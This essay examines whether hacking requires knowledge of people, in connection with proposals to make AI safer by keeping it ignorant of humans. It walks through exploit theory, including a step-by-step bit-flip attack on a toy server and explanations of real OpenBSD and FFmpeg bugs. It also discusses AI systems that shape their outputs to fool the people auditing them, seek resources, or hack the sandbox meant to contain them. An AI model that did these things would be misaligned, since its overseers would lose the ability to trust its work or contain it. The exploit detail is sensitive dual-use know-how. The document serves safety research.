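# Offensive security knowledge: technical skill, adversary modelling, and what it means for restricted AI

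## Offensive security and the proposal to build AI that knows nothing of people

Offensive security is the study and practice of breaking into computer systems. Criminals and intelligence services do it, and so do people hired by companies to find flaws in their products before attackers do. The field covers finding flaws in software (vulnerability research), turning them into working attacks (exploit development), and planning break-ins at particular organisations (intrusion planning). Breaking software means finding where its makers' assumptions fail, which could require knowledge of machines or of the people who made the assumptions.

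Some researchers have suggested making powerful AI systems safer by teaching them science and engineering while keeping them ignorant of human beings. Whether such a system could still break into computers depends on whether doing so requires knowledge of people as well as technical skill.

### From a web form to a break-in

A hypothetical online shop sells a camera for £600. When a customer presses "buy", the browser sends the shop's server a form containing the item number, quantity and price. The price is in a hidden field, which the browser doesn't display but the customer can edit because the page is on their own computer. The server charges whatever price it receives, so a customer who changes 600 to 6 gets the camera for £6.

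The shop is invented, but real shopping software has had the same flaw. Columbia University's lecture slide *Example: "Hidden" Fields* cites a February 2000 security alert about at least 11 shopping-cart programs that accepted altered form data. *CWE-472*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the general flaw, in which a web application fails to check inputs that its developers assumed could not be changed but that an outsider can control. Cookies and web addresses can have the same flaw.

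Vulnerability research produces a finding, in this case that the server takes its price from the customer. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system break one of its security rules. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, gives much the same definition, and counts flaws in how people run a system as well as flaws in its design and code. *Vulnerability*, a page from CERT/CC, a long-standing centre that coordinates the disclosure of flaws, adds that the rule may be implicit. The camera shop probably never wrote down that customers may not set their own prices, but that is still a rule. Many bugs, such as a misspelt product name, break no security rule and so are not vulnerabilities.

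Exploit development produces an *exploit*, a sequence of inputs that uses a vulnerability to break a security rule. For the camera shop, the exploit is one edited form and takes a minute to produce. Exploits usually take longer, and some vulnerabilities never yield a useful one. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) drew on records of more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all for vulnerabilities that the software's vendor had not yet publicly fixed. The median time from having an exploitable vulnerability to having a fully working exploit was 22 days. The quickest took one day and the slowest 955. These times are for human specialists a decade or more ago and are a poor guide to the pace now, but they show that finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate pieces of work.

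The shop's owner has two ways to respond. The server could look the price up in its own catalogue and ignore the form, which removes the vulnerability. Or the owner could hold back any order priced at less than half the usual amount. The flaw is then still there, and an attacker who asks for 40 per cent off still gets it, but the worst thefts become harder. A defence of this second sort is a *mitigation*: it makes vulnerabilities harder to exploit without removing them. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, draw a similar line between a patch, which rules exploitation out, and data execution prevention, which can disrupt an exploit once it has started. (Data execution prevention stops a processor from running code out of memory set aside for data.)

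An *intrusion* is a campaign against a particular organisation's systems, and intrusion planning covers it from choosing the target to reaching the goal. Suppose a gang wants fifty cameras. Whoever packs the parcels might notice an order at £6 but take one at £540 for a discount. The gang has to pick a shop, guess who looks at the orders and how often, and stop before the accountant compares sales with stock. It could learn almost none of this from the shop's code.

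Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin wrote for Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, and drew on attacks that its response team observed between 2004 and 2010. They divide an intrusion into seven phases:

1. reconnaissance, which means researching and selecting targets
2. weaponisation, which means packing an exploit together with a program for remote access
3. delivery, for instance by email attachment
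4. exploitation
5. installation of a lasting foothold
6. command and control, the channel through which the intruders direct the machines they have taken
7. actions on objectives, most often the theft of data

Hutchins and colleagues divide an intrusion into phases, and the attacker uses the exploit in the fourth. Much of the first phase consists of reading about people. In their examples, attackers search conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses and social relationships. Even the fourth phase may not need a software flaw, since an attacker can sometimes get a user to run the harmful program. RAND likewise lists research time, development time and the time to fit the exploit into an ongoing operation as separate parts of an exploit's cost.

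### Technical and strategic knowledge

*Technical knowledge* is knowledge of how things or artefacts behave, and it stays true whatever other agents decide to do. For example, water boils at about 100 °C at sea-level pressure, and a chemist can rely on this even if a rival knows it too.

*Strategic knowledge* is knowledge of what other agents will believe or do, and of how to act accordingly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article, a person facing nature can ask what to do given what is likely to happen, while a person facing other reasoners must ask how to respond to them, given that they have beliefs about what that person will do.

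The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* article discusses a scene from Shakespeare's *Henry V*. At Agincourt, the king orders the killing of his French prisoners in full view of the enemy because, he says, they may free themselves and threaten his position. A game theorist could add that his own soldiers see the killing, and see that the French have seen it, so they know what to expect if they lose and have every reason to stand and fight. The article calls the king's stated reason non-strategic because it does not depend on what anyone thinks he will do. For security, it is more useful to count any reason that depends on a forecast about people as strategic, including the forecast that prisoners will rise up. Even a burglar who knows only that the guard goes for coffee at three has a model of the guard. Both of Henry's reasons are strategic in this wider sense, though the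 second requires a much richer picture of other minds.

Knowledge about artefacts needs careful classification because people design them. Knowing how a lock's pins move is technical knowledge, even though a locksmith chose their arrangement, while knowing that a particular householder keeps a spare key under the flowerpot is strategic. Software is an artefact too, and much of what follows depends on how far an attacker can get by studying the software itself.

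### The case for AI without human models

*Domain restriction* means limiting what an AI system learns to chosen subjects, so that it lacks the knowledge some harms require. The version most relevant here excludes knowledge of people. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for it in *Thoughts on Human Models*, when much safety research was instead pursuing systems that learn what humans want from their statements, choices and approval. All such systems contain *human models*. In the broad sense, a human model is any representation inside an AI system that can be used to predict human beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Kumar and Garrabrant were writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level.

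Their leading argument concerns audits. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it on invented city data, and it returns sensible-looking plans with metrics and arguments attached. When deciding whether to build what it proposes, they can judge the plans only by whether they look good. That is decent evidence that the plans are good if the system has no model of human judgement, but weaker evidence if it has one, because it may have designed the plans to appeal to the people judging them.

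Suppose half of all candidate plans are good, and a good plan passes inspection 90 per cent of the time. If bad plans pass 10 per cent of the time, a plan that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If a system that understands its inspectors gets bad plans past them 60 per cent of the time, that chance falls to 60 per cent, even though the inspectors have changed nothing. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this using mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. Human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the process that audits them, so the audit is less independent. They compare this to a student preparing from past papers, which makes the student's marks a less reliable measure of whether they know the subject.

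Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out human models does not fully solve this problem. Developers who reject a flawed design, repair the system and try again are selecting for designs whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its judges every time it runs. This seems right for a handful of repairs but is less clear for thousands of automated ones.

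The second argument is that even a sound theory of safe AI may be implemented with bugs, and a faulty system does less harm if what it knows has little to do with human preferences. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a flipped sign in the objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, which is a nuisance, but one meant to satisfy human preferences would work against them, which could be a catastrophe. Accurately encoded values also give third parties something to threaten. And a system that models people well is close, in the space of possible designs, to one that manipulates them. Kumar and Garrabrant give less weight to the worries that a detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that modelling agents might produce agent-like parts inside the system. They consider the added risk from the second of these small.

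Kumar and Garrabrant also describe the difficulties of building AI without human models. Human preferences are the obvious source of information about what would be useful, and without them somebody has to specify each task without referring to people. Explicit specifications tend to leave out things their writers care about. Modelling humans may also be the best way to perform well at many tasks. If a system did solve theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it is still not obvious how anyone would use that to bring about a better future. Even puzzles carry traces of the people who set them, so a restricted code model might learn something about people by accident. Kumar and Garrabrant say their arguments are not meant to be decisive. They call for more engineering work on systems without human models, which they regarded as neglected.

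### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, described a more concrete version of the idea, which he called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems from these fields, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting its internal workings) to check that it is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox. He expected the main benefit to be that, without complex models of human behaviour, the AI would be much less able to trick people.

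Hubinger put each of his 11 proposals to the same four tests. The first, outer alignment, is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective. He thought STEM AI probably fails this test because, in the limit, the best solver of technical problems would seek resources and freedom of action, like anything else with goals, and so come into conflict with humans. The proposal therefore depends on the second test, inner alignment, which is whether training yields a model that tries to do what its trainers intended. For STEM AI, this means keeping the model inside its subjects, but Hubinger noted that a model that considers only what is in the sandbox might still build other models that look outside it. He suggested either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to reach goals, or ensuring that such a search never considers the consequences of its outputs.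 The absence of human models might make both easier.

The other two tests are about competitiveness. One is whether a developer with a reasonable lead could do the training without losing that lead. Hubinger left this open because machine learning had already made progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but nobody knew how well those methods would scale compared with training on language. Developers have since mostly chosen language, and today's leading models learned from enormous quantities of human writing, so a STEM AI would have to be trained from scratch on much less data.

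The last test is whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI for. Hubinger called this one of the biggest sticking points, then gave reasons for some optimism. Protein folding or nanotechnology alone might bring larger economic gains than any other kind of advanced AI, and might give the system's owners a lead large enough to allow careful work on more general systems. But STEM AI could not help with that work, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people, and STEM AI's safety depends on never doing so. By his account, it was the only one of the 11 proposals with this defect. It could even leave the world worse off if its inventions made advanced AI easier to build before anyone had learned how to align it.

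### The disagreement between Garrabrant and Shah

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to the whole direction in a comment on the 2019 essay. He argued that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain, so 20 bits pick out one behaviour from about a million. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits, and a system with that much information about human wishes understands humans very well, whether or not anyone set out to teach it. So there is a limit to how useful a system without human models can be, and whoever builds one must be able to accept second-best performance. Shah thought that plausible only in unusual futures, such as one where a single developer is far ahead of everyone else.

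By 2021, when the two argued at length, Garrabrant's own reasons had changed. He now cared most about whether an overseer could tell permitted thinking from forbidden thinking. He thought that with twenty years of effort, people might learn to distinguish a machine thinking about physics from one thinking about humans, but he saw no hope of distinguishing a machine that models its overseers legitimately from one that models them in order to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about people would require only the first distinction.

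Shah agreed that manipulation is harder to spot in a system whose task sits close to it, and was glad to see AI pushed towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He also came to accept that supervising how a system reasons, as well as what it concludes, gives it information about its supervisors. This might multiply the human information in a physics system tenfold (a figure he said he had made up), but add only one per cent in a marketing system. He still would not give up such supervision. He expected it to work well enough to prevent manipulation, and rated plans that rely on it over a hundred times more likely to succeed than plans without human models. He also worried that a STEM system far beyond human ability that wanted resources would have a reason to study the humans who control them, and could learn quickly.

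They disagreed less than this may suggest, since both thought the approach without human models was unlikely to work. Garrabrant wanted to keep it open as an option because its risks differ in kind from those of human oversight, and because none of the alternatives satisfied him. Their disagreement was mostly about how far each trusted human oversight and had little to do with the nature of any particular skill, which is what needs settling for hacking.

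### Where offensive security fits

Code seems to be a permitted subject for a STEM AI. Programming languages have exact rules, a program does the same thing whoever is watching, and software engineering is a kind of engineering. A developer assembling the training data would have good reason to include code.

Kumar and Garrabrant list hacking into "our supposedly secure systems" among the things an AGI might do that humans would disapprove of, along with hiding its intentions and manipulating people outright. They say all of these are much easier with a good psychological model of humans, which a system could use to infer what mistakes people might make or what loopholes they might overlook. If so, ignorance of people also gives some protection against hacking. Otherwise, a STEM AI that is bad at conversation might still be very good at hacking, and might be able to hack the software sandbox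 meant to contain it.

They say "easier", not "impossible without", and they do not separate finding a flaw from planning a campaign. The camera shop suggests that this distinction matters. The flaw there began as a developer's belief that nobody would alter a hidden field, but an attacker could find it without thinking about the developer, by changing each field in turn and watching what the server charges. MITRE rates automated analysis of source code as highly effective against this type of weakness, and such tools trace how data flows through a program without representing its author. However, somebody had to specify which patterns the tools look for, and somebody had to know that a shop does not want to sell cameras for £6. The gang's guess about who checks the orders is different, because it could not be worked out from the program.

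Reasoning about an opponent in the abstract falls between knowing machines and knowing people. An attacker can do it, as a chess program does, without knowing that the opponent is human. Shah thought that anyone who tries to exclude the reasoning behind a betrayal should probably exclude this too, and Garrabrant found it worrying, though less so than knowledge of actual humans. A restriction that removes psychology but leaves game theory might therefore stop some attacks but not others.

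Which of vulnerability research, exploit development and intrusion planning need knowledge of other agents? For those that do, is it enough to know the limits of an opponent's powers, or to treat the opponent as a rational player, or must the attacker know how people behave, including their habits and errors?

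## The exploit as a program for an unintended machine

Of the three activities, exploit development is the strongest candidate for being purely technical, because the attacker starts with a vulnerability already in hand. People who do this work have long described it as programming a computer that nobody meant to build. If they are right, an exploit developer needs to understand how that computer behaves and can ignore the people who made it.

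### How exploits came to look like programs

*Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) traces this view through some fifteen years of hackers' writing. It begins with the buffer overflow, in which a program copies input into a reserved stretch of memory without checking its length. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, which may hold the address of the code to run next. In the version hackers taught in the 1990s, the input contained the attacker's own small program, and the new address sent the processor to it.

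Bratus and colleagues point out that the attack depended on the target's own code, though readers tended to concentrate on the attacker's small program. The target's copying loop delivered the data, and its return instruction made the jump. In 1997 a hacker known as Solar Designer showed that attackers didn't need to supply a program. The target already had library code in memory that could start a command shell, so attackers only had to arrange the data as that code expected. By 2000 hackers were chaining several borrowed pieces of code together, and soon they were using any helpful snippet, whatever its original purpose, as if it were one instruction of an odd computer.

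A *weird machine* is the unintended computer that appears when a program keeps running after entering a state its design does not include. An exploit is a program for that machine. Bratus and colleagues regard an exploit as a constructive proof, since anyone who runs it can see the target perform a computation that its owners thought impossible. *What are Weird Machines?*, a history page at Dartmouth College, dates the name to a 2009 talk.

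They describe three steps in building an exploit. The attacker finds features of the target that let input change its internal state, reduces their effects to a few reliable operations, and combines these into a program. These steps require close study of memory, libraries and input handling, but no guesses about anyone's behaviour.

### Sane, transitory and weird states

The idea stayed informal until 2017, when Thomas Dullien, a security researcher who worked at Google, defined it exactly in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*. He starts from the *intended machine*, the program its developer meant to write, which by definition has no bugs. He describes it as a set of states and permitted transitions. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push locks it again. Most programs have far too many states to draw, and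 the intended machine often exists only as a rough idea, but the number of states is finite because computers have finite memory.

Developers have only a general-purpose computer, so they write software that makes it imitate the machine they want. Dullien therefore treats all software as an emulator. He defines one mapping from each intended state to the computer states that can represent it, and another that leads back from computer states to intended ones. Many computer states represent nothing in the design. This gives three classes:

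- A *sane* state represents some state of the intended machine.
- A *transitory* state occurs partway through an intended transition. Whatever input arrives, the computer goes on to the intended destination, and it produces no output on the way.
- A *weird* state is any other state.

Suppose the turnstile's software records the lock's state as 0 or 1 in a memory cell. If the cell ends up holding a 7, the turnstile is in a weird state. Dullien thinks programming mistakes are probably the most common cause of weird states, but he also lists bit flips in hardware and damage to stored copies of a program.

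A program usually cannot detect that it has entered a weird state. It goes on applying the transitions that its developer wrote for sane states, and each new input moves it from one weird state to another. Dullien suggests swapping the usual roles of program and data here, so that the attacker's inputs are the instructions and the code is part of the computer that carries them out. This description is mathematically equivalent to the usual one, and the difference hardly matters while the program stays sane, because inputs can reach only the states that the design allows. From a weird state, an attacker can reach unmapped states using instructions that nobody designed, but must work out what each instruction does from the code and the starting state.

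Dullien defines exploitation as setup, instantiation and programming. Setup means steering the program into a suitable sane state. Instantiation means moving it from there into a weird state. Programming means sending inputs until one of the intended machine's security properties fails. A *security property* is a statement about states, inputs and outputs that the specification requires to be true. The definition refers to a person only indirectly, through the idea of an intended machine.

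### A server with 5,000 secrets

Dullien's example is a server that stores up to 5,000 pairs, each made up of a password and a secret. Both are nonzero 32-bit numbers, so each has about 4.3 billion possible values. A client sends two numbers. If the first matches a stored password, the server prints the matching secret and deletes the pair. Otherwise it stores the two numbers as a new pair. It prints zero as an error message if either number is zero or if it has no room.

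Nobody should get a secret without knowing or guessing its password. To make this exact, Dullien describes a game. The attacker chooses a program that will send messages to the server, or a random mixture of such programs. The defender draws a password and a secret at random. The attacker's program sends some setup messages, the defender stores the pair, and the attacker's program sends some more. The security property is that, for every program the attacker could choose,

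P(server prints the defender's secret) ≤ (setup messages + later messages) / 2³²

This means that no attacker can do better than guessing. A million messages give a chance of at most about 1 in 4,300.

Dullien then writes the server twice for a simple imaginary computer that keeps programs separate from data, so that nobody can inject code. He lets the attacker stop the server once, at any moment after the defender has stored the pair, flip a single bit of memory and let the server continue. The attacker can flip any bit except those in the seven cells that serve as the processor's registers.

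The faster version of the server uses a linked list. Each record takes up three neighbouring cells, which hold a password, a secret and a link (the address of another record). The server keeps its unused records in a second list. To break this version, the attacker stores three pairs, lets the defender store theirs, retrieves two of the three and stores two new ones. These steps are all normal use, and they leave one of the attacker's records just before the defender's in memory, with a link to it from another of the attacker's records. The attacker then flips the last bit of that link, which changes it from 6 to 7, so the server looks for the record one cell too late.

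| Cell | What it holds | What the server takes it for after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | link, now 7 instead of 6 | link |
| 6 | attacker's password | nothing (skipped) |
| 7 | attacker's secret | password |
| 8 | link | secret |
| 9 | defender's password | link |
| 10 | defender's secret | not part of this record |

The attacker chose the number in cell 7, so they can send it as a password. The server finds a match, prints the useless contents of cell 8 and deletes what it treats as a record. The deletion writes 12, the address of the first free record, into the link cell. That cell held the defender's password, so the password is now 12. The attacker sends 12 and receives the defender's secret. The whole attack takes nine messages and succeeds every time, whereas nine guesses would succeed about once in 477 million attempts.

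The slower version has no links. It searches in order through 5,000 fixed slots, each with one cell for a password and one for a secret. Dullien proves that the flip gives an attacker almost no advantage here, by showing how an attacker without the flip could get the same output.

Suppose the flip changes one bit of a stored password. An attacker who knew that password could have retrieved the pair and stored it again with the bit changed, and one who didn't know it doesn't know the new password either. A flip in a stored secret has much the same effect, and in both cases the server is still in a sane state.

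A flip can also produce a weird state, such as one where a pair has a secret of zero. The right password then gets the attacker only a zero, which anyone can get by sending an invalid message. The flip may also give two pairs the same password. The server then returns whichever secret it finds first and goes back to a sane state, and Dullien shows how to get the same secrets without the flip. Dullien (2016), in *Understanding the fundamentals of attacks*, adds the case of a flip in an empty slot. A password created there yields only a zero, and if the flip creates a secret instead, the server still treats the slot as empty and overwrites it.

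Because the server searches in order, the imitator may need to put a pair in a particular slot. At worst this means filling 4,999 other slots with dummy pairs and then emptying them, which takes 9,998 messages, rounded up by Dullien to 10,000. The flip is therefore worth at most 10,000 extra guesses, or an added chance of about 1 in 430,000.

The two versions imitate the same intended machine but arrange their data differently, so knowing what the developer wanted would not reveal which one is exploitable. The attack on the linked list does not depend on a programming error, since the bit flip would break a perfectly written version too. Dullien's slides therefore distinguish provable correctness, which means that no software route leads into a weird state, from non-exploitability, which means that every weird state a given attacker can reach leads back to harmless sane states.

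### What the proof assumes about people

In Dullien's game, the attacker can be any program, so the result for the flat array covers every strategy, including any that a psychologist might devise. The defender draws two random numbers, sends them once and does nothing more, whereas a person might notice the strange requests or change their password. The server is a *fixed target*, a system that does not change in response to the attacker during the attack.

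Dullien's theorem assumes that the defender chooses a random password, so knowing the defender would not help an attacker guess it. Real people choose passwords badly. If this defender had picked one at random from a list of 10,000 popular passwords, nine guesses from that list would succeed about once in 1,100 attempts, even against the flat array. The theorem does not rule this out. It shows that an attacker can break the linked list with knowledge of the program alone, but leaves open how much an attacker on a real system could gain from knowing the users.

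Dullien also assumes that the attacker already knows the code and the memory layout, has a ready-made way into a weird state, and knows which number is worth stealing. Somebody attacking an unfamiliar system has to find all of this out. Without the code, they might guess that the program uses a linked list because programmers often use them, a guess that relies on a little knowledge about people. So the formal case for exploitation as technical knowledge is strong for exploit development against a known program, but has little bearing on vulnerability research or intrusion planning.

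### Whether a specification can replace the developer's intention

Even exploit development seems to depend on someone's intentions in deciding what counts as a flaw. Dullien holds that nobody can define a software flaw without considering what a bug-free version would have been. A server that prints a secret to whoever sends 12 is doing what its code and memory dictate, and this counts as a failure only because somebody wanted a server that keeps secrets. Bratus and Shubina, who argue against regulating exploits in *Avoiding a War on Unauthorized Computation*, likewise say that the technical difference between exploit programming and ordinary programming lies in what the target's engineers did not anticipate or want.

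Whether something is an exploit therefore depends partly on human intention, but an attacker may need to know very little about that intention. For the toy server, one sentence describes as much of it as the attacker needs, and Dullien writes that sentence as a formula. A program that searched for violations of the formula would not need a model of the developer.

Paykin, Mertens and colleagues (2019), in *Weird Machines as Insecure Compilation*, try to remove the developer's intentions from the definition of an exploit. Programmers usually write in a high-level language, and a compiler translates their code into a lower-level language that the computer can run. The rules of the high-level language determine what the original program can do. Paykin and colleagues define an exploit as an interaction with the translated program that produces behaviour no interaction with the original could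 produce.

In one of their examples, the original program asks for a user's number and looks up that user's record. The translated program treats the number as text, so someone who types a fragment of database language instead can get every user's record. The original could never release more than one record at a time. Anyone who knows the rules of both languages can show that this is an exploit without asking what the programmer intended.

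Paykin and colleagues' definition also covers attacks that Dullien leaves out. In the abstract of a talk on his paper, Dullien (2018) excludes protocol weaknesses, problems present by design, and side channels, which leak information through such things as computation time. Paykin and colleagues discuss a password checker that compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes longer to answer when more of the first letters are right. For a password of eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can time the answers needs at most 208 guesses, compared with up to 209 billion for one who cannot. This counts as an exploit because the rules of the original language do not let anyone observe time. For protocols, *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) extends the weird-machine idea to the software that secures web connections, and reports bypassing an authentication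 check by reordering messages and events, without corrupting any memory.

However, the rules of a language are an imperfect substitute for what people want. If the rules set no limit on memory, a program that runs out of it on a real computer counts as exploited. Paykin and colleagues admit that a program that stores its users' passwords in plain text counts as unexploitable, because the translation faithfully reproduces a bad original. The camera shop would also count as unexploitable if its source code made the server charge whatever price the form contained. That would count as a flaw only if somebody had written down that prices come from the catalogue. Paykin and colleagues also had to debate whether certain harmless oddities were exploits, and decided using their own informal sense of the word.

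A good specification can replace the intention. Its author needed to understand what people wanted, but a reader can check a program against it line by line. Where there is no specification, an attacker can use rules that nearly every program should obey, such as never letting outsiders make it write outside its own memory. These rules catch many serious bugs but would miss the £6 camera.

Bratus and colleagues write that successful exploitation is always evidence of someone's incorrect assumptions about what a system can compute. *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary on weird machines inside processors, gives a reason to doubt that attackers should therefore study that person. The programmer's initial error is only one of many ways to reach the same weird machine, and fixing it leaves the others available. The commentary mentions more than 50 families of unintended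 behaviour that affect all modern high-performance processors. Whole industries shared the assumptions behind those designs, so an attacker would learn more about those assumptions from the processor than from any one engineer.

### Tools that know nothing of people

Automated tools offer a more practical test, since attackers and defenders have for years used programs that don't model humans. A *fuzzer* runs a target on many altered inputs and watches for crashes. A "greybox" fuzzer also observes a little of what happens inside the target, such as which parts of the code each input reaches, and uses this to choose what to try next. *Symbolic execution* treats the input as a set of unknowns and records the conditions that lead the program down a given path. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying logical conditions, then looks for an input that meets them.

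In 2009 Sean Heelan combined these ideas to generate exploits automatically, as he recounts in *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters*. His system took an input that crashed a program and expressed the path to the crash as a formula. It then added a condition describing a successful exploit and used a solver to look for an input that satisfied both. This worked on some programs with few protections. The condition for success concerned only the contents of memory, so the system didn't need to know what the program's author had intended.

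Other systems of the period worked similarly. According to Heelan, these included every entrant in the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated hacking systems. Nearly all of them targeted overflows on the stack, the area of memory where a program keeps its return addresses. In 2016, Heelan reviewed the field and found nobody generating exploits for browsers or operating-system kernels, and nobody handling the defence that randomises memory addresses.

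He thought they shared the conceptual mistake of expecting a crashing input to turn into an exploit in one step. A human developer usually treats a crash as a starting point, discards most of the input that caused it, and builds an attack in several stages. This fits Dullien's definition, in which the programming comes after setup and instantiation.

Dullien identified another obstacle in the 2011 talk *Exploitation and state machines*. Whether a program can reach a flaw often depends on what has happened to it earlier. For example, a mail server may accept nothing else until it receives a greeting, and a tool that examines only the path to the flaw will not discover that it has to send one. Putting the program in the right state may first require putting it in another, and so on.

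Dullien also reduced a real overflow to about 60 lines of code and reported that no static analyser (a tool that examines code without running it) could distinguish the flawed version from the repaired one. The flaw appeared only after the program had cycled between two internal states many times. The analysers merged their records of different states to keep the analysis manageable. If a pointer could be anywhere from 0 to 4 in one state and from 0 to 2 in another, they recorded 0 to 4 for both, which included combinations that could never occur. With each pass through the loop, they lost more of the information needed to detect the flaw.

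For his doctorate, Heelan divided exploit generation into stages and used greybox search for each. One stage has to place two blocks next to each other in the heap, the area of memory that a program hands out on request, so that an overflow from one will damage the other. His first method tried arrangements at random. A later one did far better with a genetic algorithm, which creates new candidates from the best earlier ones. It scored candidates by the distance between the two blocks. The system could also start from an assumed heap layout, check whether an exploit would follow, and only then run the slow search for a way to produce that layout. In 2019 he tested the complete system, Gollum, on ten vulnerabilities in the interpreters that run PHP and Python programs. It found operations useful for exploits and in some cases built whole exploits.

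Heelan supplied the vulnerabilities that Gollum started from, and his designs let a human expert fill in any stage that had no good automatic method. These systems therefore drew on human expertise, though none of them needed to model a person while running. The obstacles that stopped them were hidden program states, memory layouts and the number of possibilities. Heelan and Dullien do not list a lack of knowledge about the developer among these obstacles. This is decent evidence that the missing knowledge was technical, although a human expert who supplied it might have used some sense of how programmers usually work.

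Tools such as fuzzers are well behind current AI, but they have no knowledge of people, so their success can show that such knowledge was unnecessary. A language model's success at writing an exploit can't show this, because the model has learned from human writing.

### Cryptanalysis

Cryptanalysis, the search for weaknesses in codes and ciphers, is the extreme case of technical attack. The designers of a modern cipher normally publish it in full and state what an attacker should be unable to do. A mathematical break of the cipher works even against bug-free software. In Dullien's terms, the attack involves no weird state, because the intended machine itself lacks a security property that people thought it had.

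Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that its researchers found using Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affects systems in current use.

*some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains why the HAWK attack is easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. The AES result is a subtler gain in speed. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, may help with such results, but it depends heavily on how the theorem is formulated, which often takes a human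 expert to judge. A computer can confirm that a statement holds but not that it is the statement people cared about, and software specifications have a similar problem.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement on recent advances in cryptography* that each company's researchers had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while they were testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the American standards institute, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

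Knowledge of a weakness that has always existed in the mathematics is purely technical. It is harder to judge whether finding the weakness took any knowledge of people. Anthropic and OpenAI do not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work the models did, or whether the models derived the attacks from the mathematics alone or used hints in what cryptographers had written about their designs.

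## Assumptions in the code and assumptions in the designer's mind

An exploit developer starts with a flaw, and somebody has to find it first. People in security often describe that search as looking for the assumptions that a system's designers made. Taken literally, the description leads to an argument that hacking is a branch of psychology:

1. Exploiting software means reasoning about its designers' assumptions.
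2. Assumptions are states of mind.
3. So exploiting software means modelling minds.

If the argument works, an AI system that knows nothing of people should be a poor hacker, and Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal would bring a large extra safety benefit. But "assumption" has three meanings. Take a line of code that divides a shop's takings by its number of customers:

- The line works only if the number of customers is not zero. This is a *condition* the code needs, and it would be one even if a monkey had typed the line.
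- A reader can conclude that whoever wrote the line took the number to be above zero. This is an *inferred belief*.
- The programmer may have considered a day without customers and decided that it would never happen. This would be a *thought* that somebody actually had. The programmer may equally have been thinking about lunch.

The second premise holds only for thoughts, since conditions are not states of mind. The first premise is most plausible for conditions, since an attacker wins by making a condition fail. The argument is valid only if "assumption" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means a thought in both, the first premise becomes the claim that attackers have to work out what somebody was thinking, which could easily be false. Inferred beliefs are harder to classify, because it is unclear whether a belief that a reader infers from code has to be in anyone's head.

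### Two old bugs as matters of logic

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains two long-lived flaws that Anthropic's model found and the maintainers have since patched. The flaws are more informative than the model's success in finding them, because each comes down to a condition that anyone can write out in full.

One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the sender numbers the bytes and the receiver reports which ranges have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. When a report arrives, it deletes any gap that the report fills, and it adds a new gap at the end of the list if the report starts beyond everything acknowledged so far. If a single report caused it to delete the only gap and add a new one, the machine would crash,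 because the code would try to attach the new gap to a record that no longer existed.

Both can happen only if the report's starting number is at or below the start of the gap and also above the last byte acknowledged. The gap lies below that byte, so no number on an ordinary number line can meet both requirements.

These numbers, however, wrap around like the hours on a clock, returning to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which is reliable only when the two are less than half the circle apart. On a twelve-hour clock, the equivalent rule is that one hour comes before another if the second is less than six hours ahead of the first. Suppose the gap starts at 12 and the last acknowledged byte is at 2. Then 7 comes before 12, which is five hours ahead, but also after 2, which is five hours back.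 So 7 counts as both below the gap and above the last acknowledged byte. Real sequence numbers are never so far apart, but the code checked only the end of a reported range and not its start, so an outsider could supply a start that was that far away.

This explanation concerns only arithmetic and a list, and leaves open what the programmer thought. The flaw is the same whether they believed that checking the end of the range was enough, copied the comparison from elsewhere, or meant to add the other check and forgot.

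The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video. Its decoder for a common video format divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns each small block of the picture. Each entry can hold a number from 0 to 65,535, and the decoder first fills the table with 65,535 to mark every block as unowned. The counter that numbers the slices can go higher than that, so in a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice gets the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats a block that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its own memory.

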